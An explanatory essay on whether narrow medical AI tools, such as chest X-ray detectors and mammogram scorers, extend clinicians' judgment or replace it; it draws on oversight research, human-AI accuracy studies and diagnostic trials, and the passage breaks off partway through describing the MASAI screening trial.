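# How narrow AI tools can extend a person's judgment instead of replacing it

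## What it means for a tool to extend judgment

Radiology has both AI tools that help a person reach a decision and tools that make the decision themselves. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared qXR-Detect, Qure.ai's program for analysing chest X-rays. It draws boxes around suspicious regions, and a radiologist, family doctor or emergency doctor then works out what the boxes contain (Imaging Technology News, 2026). In September 2026 another company, Vara, obtained European certification for breast-screening software that issues the result itself. When an exam is normal, the software can file the report in any of 32 countries without a radiologist reviewing it, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

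Both products are narrow tools, meaning AI systems that their makers built and tested for one bounded task. So narrowness alone doesn't determine whether a tool helps someone judge or judges in their place. That depends on what judging involves. It has at least four parts: framing the question, weighing the evidence, choosing, and answering for the choice. A doctor reading the chest X-ray of a patient who has been coughing for a month has to decide what she is looking for, and whether the cough is the right place to start. She weighs a faint shadow against last year's film and the patient's history, then orders a CT scan or sends the patient home. If that decision turns out badly, she has to explain it to the patient, to colleagues and perhaps to a court.

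qXR-Detect takes over part of the weighing. It also does a little of the framing, because it marks only the kinds of finding that Qure.ai built it to detect. The doctor can still look outside the boxes, and the choice and the explaining stay with her. Vara's software does the weighing and the choosing for every exam it reports. The framing happened long before, when a screening programme settled what it was screening for. Answering for the choice becomes an odd business. The manufacturer or the clinic can answer for the software's overall record, but nobody can say why this particular woman's exam looked normal to them, because nobody looked. If the software misses a cancer and calls the exam normal, that exam lands in exactly the pile that no radiologist has to open.

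This describes only which parts of the work have moved from a person to a machine. It is not a criticism of Vara's software, which could in principle miss fewer cancers than a tired radiologist does.

Plenty of products fall between these two. In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two devices that analyse a chest X-ray and draft a written report for a radiologist to review (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The radiologist still formally makes the decision, but the draft already proposes one, whereas a box around a spot leaves the radiologist to decide what the spot is. One radiologist might read the X-ray afresh and use the draft only to save typing, while another might sign it with barely a change. The product's description is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how the radiologist is using the draft.

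The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes that US doctors use to report their services, sorts medical software by its output in the May 2026 revision of *CPT Appendix S*. "Assistive" software supplies relevant data and draws no conclusion. "Augmentative" software computes something new, such as a risk score, and leaves the interpretation to others. "Autonomous" software produces the interpretation itself, at one of three levels. At Level I, it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a doctor must accept or reject. At Level II, the recommended action goes ahead unless a doctor stops it in time. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues until a doctor intervenes.

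The word "autonomous" fits Level I poorly. Most people would call it decision support, meaning software that informs or advises a person who makes the decision. In the plainer sense, an autonomous system's output takes effect without a person judging the case. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that, after four years of applications, applicants and reviewers also wanted clearer lower boundaries, especially between assistive and augmentative software, and that doctors wanted to know when an output could stand without their own interpretation.

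### Four places where a machine can step in

An older scheme from engineering handles the in-between cases better, because it doesn't try to give each product a single label. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work that a machine can take on into four functions:

1. gathering information
2. analysing it
3. selecting a decision or action
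4. carrying the action out

Each of the four functions has its own scale, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can be high on one scale and low on another. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to set each level mainly by its effect on human performance, and only then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes, because automation changes what people do and can give them new coordinating work as well as taking work away.

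The two middle functions correspond roughly to weighing and choosing. The scales don't cover framing the question or taking responsibility for the choice, because the model begins after somebody has decided what information matters and ends when the action is done.

Some software scores mammograms for how suspicious they look. A radiographer and an X-ray machine gather the information, and the software analyses it. Who makes the decision depends on how the clinic uses the score. If the score appears beside the image and a radiologist reads both, the software performs only the second function, analysis. If the clinic files every low-scoring exam as normal without anyone opening it, the software also performs the third function, decision, for those exams, even if its code is unchanged.

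An app that describes photos to a blind user falls elsewhere on the four scales. The user points a phone at a milk carton, and the app reports what the carton is and what date is on it. The app may run on a large language model (LLM), a general text-producing AI model of the kind that powers chatbots, which the product can confine to this one job. The app does nearly all the gathering and analysing, and the user alone decides whether to drink the milk. A wrong date can still determine that decision, because a blind user often has only the description to go on, whereas a doctor can look outside the box on an X-ray. The app can therefore influence the user more than its low ratings for choice and action suggest.

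Word prediction helps a person who cannot speak spell a message that a device will say aloud. The software uses only the letters entered so far. It analyzes them to rank likely next words, influences the user's choice by showing a shortlist, and carries out the action when the device speaks the message. Even so, the user usually knows what they meant to say before the list appears and can spot a wrong word at a glance. They might still accept a word that is only nearly right when it saves twenty keystrokes.

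The four scales record only the stage at which a machine steps in, but what the person can compare its output with also matters.

### Three older arguments about people and machines

The hope that computers would strengthen human thinking goes back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting six experiments into comparable form, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. Although he admitted that he had studied only himself, he drew from this a division of labour in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work in between.

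Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems that engineers had meant to automate fully but couldn't. The people in those systems did whatever the machine couldn't, and were there "more to help than to be helped". We can still ask of any tool whether it serves the person's purposes or the person fills its gaps. Licklider's division of tasks between people and computers has aged less well. He gave computers "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching because computers in 1960 were bad at both, but pattern-matching is now the purpose of a mammogram scorer. He did expect machines to overtake the human brain in most functions eventually.

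*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) gives the best-known illustration of how a tool might extend a person's judgment. An architect designs a building with the help of a computer "clerk". He wonders whether glare from the windows might blind drivers on the road above, and the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect thought of the drivers and will decide what to do about the window, but he could hardly have worked out the timing of the glare unaided.

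Engelbart can't easily be called a champion of narrow tools, though. He said he did not mean "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations", and a program that draws boxes on X-rays fits that description fairly well. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their equipment, language and methods, and that idea applies to narrow tools too. A hospital that buys a better detector but doesn't change how its doctors work or train has improved one component, and the whole system may not improve with it.

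In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators watched. She pointed out that a designer who considers operators unreliable tries to remove them, but still leaves them every task the designer couldn't work out how to automate. One of those tasks is monitoring, which people are bad at. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

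Her deeper objection is that the operator can't properly check the computer's decisions. The plant installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria, so the operator can't follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgment wasn't good enough for the job, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to check the computer's work. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible. And when the operator does have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so an operator who has had less practice needs more skill than normal running requires.

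She also did not think that advice from a computer was automatically safer than control by one. She cited a 1980 experiment by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Not all of this applies to a reading room, because a mammogram doesn't change and a radiologist can take another minute over it, unlike someone facing a runaway chemical process. But the vigilance problem applies closely. When a tool is nearly always right, its user can check its output for long stretches without finding an error, and the rare error looks like everything that came before it.

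### Why "a human is in the loop" settles little

Organisations that use AI for serious decisions often reassure people that a human is in the loop. The phrase means only that there is a person somewhere between the machine's output and its effect. Human oversight also requires that this person can in practice understand, check, overrule and stop the system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, similarly defines oversight as active involvement, in which someone monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

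The same document describes several cases in which people were assigned to oversee an automated system but the oversight failed. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many passed the notices on without a proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. They had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

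A third case, from the English police force in Durham, is harder to interpret. Officers there used a tool called HART, which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. The officers were responsible for deciding on custody or rehabilitation, but EDPS reports that they frequently followed the rating, and treats this as a classic example of deference to a machine. Frequent agreement doesn't show deference by itself, because officers who think hard about every suspect will also agree most of the time with a tool that is usually right. To tell them apart from officers who merely defer, we would need to know how they behave when the tool is wrong.

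As EDPS points out, if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, whoever signs it. EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat that system as if it ran by itself.

Writers often conflate several ways that a person's use of a tool can go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own. Overreliance is accepting the tool's wrong outputs. The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats the two as roughly the same, judging by the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. But people can overrely on a tool without automation bias. The Robodebt staff, for example, may have had no special faith in computers and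 simply too many notices to get through. Underreliance, which is rejecting the tool's correct outputs, also does harm. Anchoring is the influence of the first opinion a person sees on their later judgments, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. A radiologist who distrusts AI but reads its draft before opening the X-ray is still exposed to anchoring.

Even a willing expert can be in a poor position to judge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four requirements for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own state (not being exhausted or drunk, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. In the paper's workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20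 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found that ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and meant to collect ideas for better interfaces, so they didn't measure how many errors got through. They do show that including a person in the process guarantees little, since these participants knew the subject and had explicit instructions to look for mistakes, but still had little time to judge.

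Whether someone using a tool is really judging depends on how narrow the task is, whether they form a view before seeing the tool's output, whether the tool's errors are easy to notice, whether they can check an output with reasonable effort, whether they are free to disagree, and whether they keep their own skill after years of use. Finding out whether the person adds anything also takes measurement, because someone who is free to overrule a more accurate tool can make the result worse.

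## Measuring whether the person still adds anything

Suppose a clinic has a tool that sorts scans into "normal" and "needs another look", and a doctor who reviews each result and can overrule it. Three numbers are enough to work out whether she improves the results. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, meaning the share of scans it sorts correctly. Let *k* be the share of its right outputs that she keeps, and *c* the share of its wrong outputs that she corrects. The accuracy of the doctor and the tool together is then:

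joint accuracy = a·k + (1 − a)·c

The first part counts the right outputs she leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones she repairs. Without her, the accuracy would be *a*. So she improves on the tool only if she repairs more outputs than she spoils:

(1 − a)·c > a·(1 − k)

Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right, and a doctor who reviews the results corrects 30 of its 100 mistakes. If she keeps 95 per cent of the correct results, she wrongly overturns 45 of them. That leaves 885 correct results, fewer than the tool's 900 without her. If she keeps 98 per cent, she overturns only 18, and the total rises to 912. She catches the same number of mistakes in both cases, but in the first she overturns too many correct results.

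With a more accurate tool, the doctor can overturn far fewer right outputs before she makes the results worse. A tool that is 99 per cent accurate makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 scans. If she fixes 3 of them, she lowers the overall accuracy once she overturns more than 3 of the 990 right outputs. Keeping 98 per cent of the right outputs was enough for her to improve on the first tool, but with this one it would lower accuracy to 97.3 per cent.

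| Tool's accuracy | Right outputs she keeps | Mistakes she fixes per 1,000 scans | Mistakes she adds per 1,000 scans | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 90% | 98% | 30 | 18 | 91.2% |
| 99% | 98% | 3 | 20 | 97.3% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 3 | 3 | 99.0% |

When a person overrules the tool on a yes-or-no question, she either fixes a mistake or makes one, so she improves accuracy only if she is right in more than half of her disagreements with it. This is hard when the tool is right 99 times in 100, because a disagreement is then probably her mistake unless she knows something particular about the case. Questions with many possible answers, such as what disease a patient has, are harder still, because she can correctly reject the tool's diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one, which doesn't improve accuracy.

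The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If a doctor catches cancers the tool missed, and her own mistakes are unnecessary repeat scans, the clinic might weight each correction ten times as heavily as each mistake. Then even the doctor in the third row, who adds 20 mistakes to fix 3, is worth having. But the clinic has to choose that weighting openly, preferably before it sees the results.

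### Better than the person, or better than both

If the doctor gets 800 of the 1,000 scans right by herself and 885 with the first tool, the result is augmentation, which means that the person does better with the tool than alone. Synergy requires the person and the tool together to do better than either would alone. There is none here, because the tool alone would have got 900 right. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a gain of 85 scans, but a hospital that read the advertisement wouldn't learn that the tool alone would have got 15 more right than the doctor did with it.

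In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from very different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is augmentation. But there was no synergy, because they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

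The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). The combination also did worse than the better of the two in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it did somewhat better than either alone (g = 0.19), although with only 34 effect sizes that gain could be due to chance. A radiologist using a mammogram scorer is doing a decision task, while someone composing a message with word prediction is doing something closer to a creation task.

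One experiment in the collection used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, so people spoiled four more answers in every hundred than they fixed. When classifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 wrong answers in every hundred, even if they kept all its right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI on it. The results fit this guess, but the experiments weren't set up to test it.

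These experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the exercise in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI, which produces text or images. They pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. The results were much the same, with augmentation of 0.53 and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong, but such errors seem unlikely to reproduce the older finding.

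Only 171 of those 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, can show whether the tool helps the person but not whether the person improves on what the tool does alone.

Some tasks don't fit the comparison. The 2024 analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. A blind person can't read the printed date on a milk carton without help, so her unaided performance can't be sensibly scored.

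Both analyses also mostly cover systems in which the AI gives its input and a person then makes the final decision. Over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 set worked this way, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 set, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts did better on both augmentation and synergy, but the researchers call this exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. A lack of feedback may also limit synergy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 papers and found tentative evidence of higher synergy where participants learned how their decisions had turned out.

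Conversation may work differently from a one-way recommendation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with an LLM. People alone got 55.5 per cent right. GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and people working with it scored higher than that. Llama-3.1-8B got only 39 per cent alone, but people working with it still did better than people alone. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve, so they can't have been only copying its answers.

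Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older set of experiments in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Their headline "synergy" scores of 16 and 24 percentage points measure improvement over the person alone, which is usually called augmentation. GPT-4o's users did pass the stricter test for synergy. But these results come from exam questions and 2024 models, and a person has less to add when the model already gets nearly everything right.

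### Doctors with a better diagnostician on the screen

The best-known medical example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial that gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

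The trial doesn't show that the doctors saw the better answer and rejected it, though some may have. The researchers had refined their own prompt for GPT-4 and gave it the full case with the questions. The doctors wrote their own prompts without training and could use the model as much or as little as they liked, so many of them may never have seen a 92 per cent answer. In that case, part of the problem was getting the output from the tool, which happens before *k* and *c* apply.

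A follow-up trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It used the same cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's and set out where they disagreed. Doctors using it averaged 82 or 85 per cent, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first, against 75 per cent with ordinary references. The AI alone averaged 87. The difference between the AI alone and the doctors using it was not statistically significant, but in a trial of 70 doctors that doesn't establish that the gap had closed. The better-designed tool closed most of the gap between the doctors and the AI, but the doctors still added nothing measurable to what the AI could do without them.

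The gap between doctors with AI and AI alone doesn't always appear. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage patients, which involves weighing treatments, tests and risks. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a paper in *Science* by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), reports that those with GPT-4 scored a median of 41 per cent and GPT-4 alone scored 42. It also reports that o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, scored 89 on the same cases. A doctor who does about as well as one model could therefore be far behind the next. However, nobody measured doctors using o1-preview on those cases, and they might have scored well above 41 too.

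The part of the *Science* paper that drew the most attention used the health records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Two experienced doctors and the model o1 each proposed diagnoses from the text of those records at three points in the patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the answers and could rarely tell which came from the model.

| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
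|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages show how often each named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The model's lead was largest when the record held the least information. By admission it had shrunk, and the model was barely ahead of the first doctor. This is good evidence that an LLM can offer a useful second opinion on a record, but weaker evidence about emergency care, where the urgent decision is often where to send the patient and what to do immediately. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to the press release describing the task as "emergency room decisions". The emergency experiment also had no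 group of doctors using o1, so it can't show whether a doctor would have improved or worsened the model's diagnoses.

Newer results mostly add to the evidence for augmentation. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then diagnosed them again. Mid-career doctors' accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent and senior doctors' from 59 to 83. Some of the gain could come from seeing each case twice. For rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that LLM suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. In October 2026, Revell reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the company's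 new system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That figure compares the system with doctors, so it doesn't show how well doctors would do with its help.

### The case for letting the better tool decide

Patients might be safer without a doctor's veto if adding the doctor makes a better tool worse. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made this case in August 2026 in the medical journal *JAMA*, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that LLMs already rival or beat doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow as models improve and doctors lose practice. AI alone tends to beat human-AI combinations once it is consistently better than people, so they think a doctor who steps in to correct its errors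 will probably make care worse.

They give two reasons why doctors would do harm, each of which lowers a term in the formula. The first is that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, which lowers *k*. The second is deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through use of a tool, which lowers *c*.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists evidence that AI can outperform doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, against 15.9 per cent for 20 internists on a large subset of them. An earlier Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, though those doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The example closest to ordinary care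 is a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under standard care. Adjusting a dose towards a measurable target is among the narrowest tasks in medicine, and some of the AI's advantage may have come from adjusting more often.

Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company, Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their argument therefore needs careful checking, and its weak point is the step from past experiments to future care. The 2024 meta-analysis shows an average loss where AI was better, and *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar across 52 clinical studies, in which AI helped clinicians but the combination rarely reached its full potential.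 But these averages largely describe people who see the AI's answer and then decide, so they don't show that every way of dividing the work must fail. Emanuel's group itself makes an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes.

Medical Economics also mentions chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. Chess suits the argument unusually well because the whole position is visible on the board, the rules determine who won, and the player's goal is already known. Most of the replies to Emanuel's group concern ways medicine differs from chess.

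The reply with the best evidence behind it is that **the tool lacks information the person has**. Brodeur and colleagues tested text only, while a doctor can also hear that a patient is struggling to breathe. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, human clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the findings, and the researchers warned against reading GPT-4's score as support for using it without a doctor. Patients can't necessarily supply the missing facts by themselves. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK used either an LLM or a source of their choice to identify a condition and decide what to do. Neither benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how poorly people did with the models, according to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*

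But this reply supports less than doctors might like, because a doctor who notices laboured breathing can type it in, and then the tool has the information too. The evidence supports having a person examine patients, ask questions and report the findings. She has good grounds to overrule the tool when she knows something it doesn't, but much weaker grounds when she only interprets the same facts differently.

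Another reply is that **tools fail on cases unlike their training data**. The evidence is mixed. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a test in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones. However, the cases in the Goh trial had never been public either, and GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on them. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview was 79.8 per cent accurate on cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5 per cent accurate on later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors do still match or beat AI on some unusual cases. But this justifies a veto only if the doctor can recognise such a case and then do better on it than the tool, and rare diseases are hard for doctors too.

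**Choices that depend on values** don't always have a right answer that the medical facts can supply, and the formula needs one. Whether a shadow is cancer has a right answer, but finding it more accurately doesn't settle whether an 85-year-old should have surgery that might give her two more years and would require a long recovery. That depends on what she wants from those years. No trial here tests this reply, and none could, because it is about what accuracy means. It supports leaving the choice to the patient, but it gives the doctor no special claim to make the diagnosis.

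The last common reply is **accountability**. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists among AI's weaknesses that it "cannot bear responsibility", and Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that who would be liable for an AI's errors remains largely unsettled. That is a good reason to keep the doctor for now, but it doesn't show that her review makes patients safer. The Robodebt staff were formally responsible for notices they barely read, which suggests that her review may not. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that authors often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely measured them.

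A more basic objection is that nearly all the comparisons score how well somebody performed a task, not how the patient did. The physician Sumant Ranji makes this point in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM-based support system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. Clinicians were using the system, so the trial isn't evidence for or against AI working alone. It does show that task scores, which both sides of this argument rely on heavily, can improve without patients doing any better.

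### What to count, and why trust won't do

A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors add anything has to record what they do when the tool is right separately from what they do when it is wrong. Their overall rate of agreement with the tool is nearly useless for this. Suppose two doctors each review 1,000 yes-or-no results from a tool that is right 900 times, and each overrules it 50 times, so both agree with it 95 per cent of the time. If one overrules only mistakes and the other overrules only correct results, the first ends up with 950 right and the second with 850.

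*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting the tool's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. The simplest measures are the rates of overreliance and underreliance, which on a yes-or-no task are 1 − *c* and 1 − *k*.

They miss something, however. A doctor who accepts a right output may have learned from it, or she may have reached the same answer already. To separate the two, researchers record her answer before she sees the tool's and again afterwards, and look only at cases where the two disagreed and one was right:

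- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which she starts out wrong, the tool is right and she switches to its answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which she starts out right, the tool is wrong and she keeps her own answer.

Suppose that in 100 cases the tool is right and the person is wrong 20 times, and the reverse happens 5 times. If she switches to the tool's answer in 15 of the 20 and keeps her own in 3 of the 5, her scores are 75 and 60 per cent. Someone who used no judgment about the tool would score 100 and 0 by always giving in, or 0 and 100 by never listening.

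Asking a doctor for a first answer changes how she works, so these scores may not apply in a clinic where the tool's output is already on the screen. Most of the research also tested people with little at stake, since 20 of the 22 studies used novices. Rare errors make *c* hard to estimate. A tool that is 99 per cent accurate makes about 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If the doctor catches 3 of them, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. A hospital can plant extra mistakes to get a better estimate, but a doctor who often sees errors no longer faces the vigilance problem Bainbridge described.

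Asking doctors whether they trust the tool would be much easier than measuring how they rely on it, but their answers wouldn't show what they do when its output is wrong. A person's trust in a system is an attitude and may not match her behaviour. As Raees and Papangelis point out, she may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with her, or distrust a system she has to use anyway.

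In the trial by Everett and colleagues, about 96 per cent of the doctors said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. In the group that answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. The doctors' reported confidence would not have helped anyone find the 12 cases where the first answer was better.

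## Narrow scope and what it does for the user

The formula for joint accuracy starts from *a*, the share of cases the tool gets right by itself. A hospital can measure *a* for a program that scores mammograms by running the program on several thousand old scans and checking which women turned out to have cancer. A general chatbot has no single *a*. It may be right 95% of the time on one kind of question and 40% on another, and the user often can't tell which kind she has asked.

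A tool can be narrow in several respects, and many products are narrow in some and wide in others:

- the task, such as spotting signs of breast cancer but not of heart disease
- the inputs, such as mammograms from one make of machine
- the population, such as women who have come for routine screening
- the form of the output, such as a score, a mark on an image, a diagnosis or a page of advice
- the permitted actions, such as reordering a worklist, cancelling a second reading or sending a patient her result

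### What the limits give the user

Limits on task, inputs and population make it possible to measure an error rate. Screening programmes mostly use two rates: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both depend on an exact definition of the task, including what counts as a case. IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, had a sensitivity of 91 per cent in one study when specialists graded the photographs by a European standard. The same software had a sensitivity of 68 per cent when they used an international standard, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*.

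How much a doctor should trust a test's flags depends on how common the disease is among the patients, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a clinic where 24 patients in 100 have the disease, a test with 87 per cent sensitivity and 91 per cent specificity flags about 21 of them and about 7 healthy people, so about three flags in four are right. Where only 5 in 100 have the disease, the same test flags about 4 of them and about 9 healthy people, so only about one flag in three is right. A doctor who learned to rely on the flags in the first clinic would rely on them too much in the second.

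A software update can also change a tool's results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one mammogram scorer. The older version gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5 per cent. Both versions gave it to only about 45 per cent of the cancers found between screening rounds.

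Someone still has to measure how well a narrow tool performs. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a later evaluation across 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw those alerts one patient at a time, so they would have struggled to notice either rate.

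A narrow tool also lets its user learn where it tends to fail. A radiologist who reads thousands of scans with the same detector may find that it often marks harmless specks of calcium, and she can then discount those marks. She will learn about its false alarms much faster than about its misses, though, because she can recognize a false alarm as soon as she looks at it, while a cancer that she and the tool both missed may turn up a year later in another clinic.

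Limits on what a tool can output and do determine how much of the question the user still frames. If the tool only marks a spot on a scan, as qXR-Detect does with its boxes, the radiologist still has to decide what the spot is, whereas a finished diagnosis already includes that decision. Sánchez thinks this may explain why AI has helped doctors in narrow detection tasks, such as reading mammograms and finding growths in the bowel, while GPT-4 didn't measurably help them with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a mark by looking at the spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

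Sánchez calls this a hypothesis, and the evidence on open-ended diagnosis comes from only one trial, by Goh and colleagues. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, the task was just as broad, but doctors did improve when an LLM set out where its analysis differed from theirs. A better form of output may therefore make up for some of the difficulty of a broad task.

### How the MASAI trial divided the work

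The best evidence on a narrow tool in everyday use comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in southwest Sweden. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. This finds more cancers than a single reading, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial program trained on more than 200,000 earlier exams.

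Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened to each scan in the AI group:

1. Transpara gave the exam a risk score from 1 to 10. Its settings aimed to put roughly a tenth of all exams at each score.
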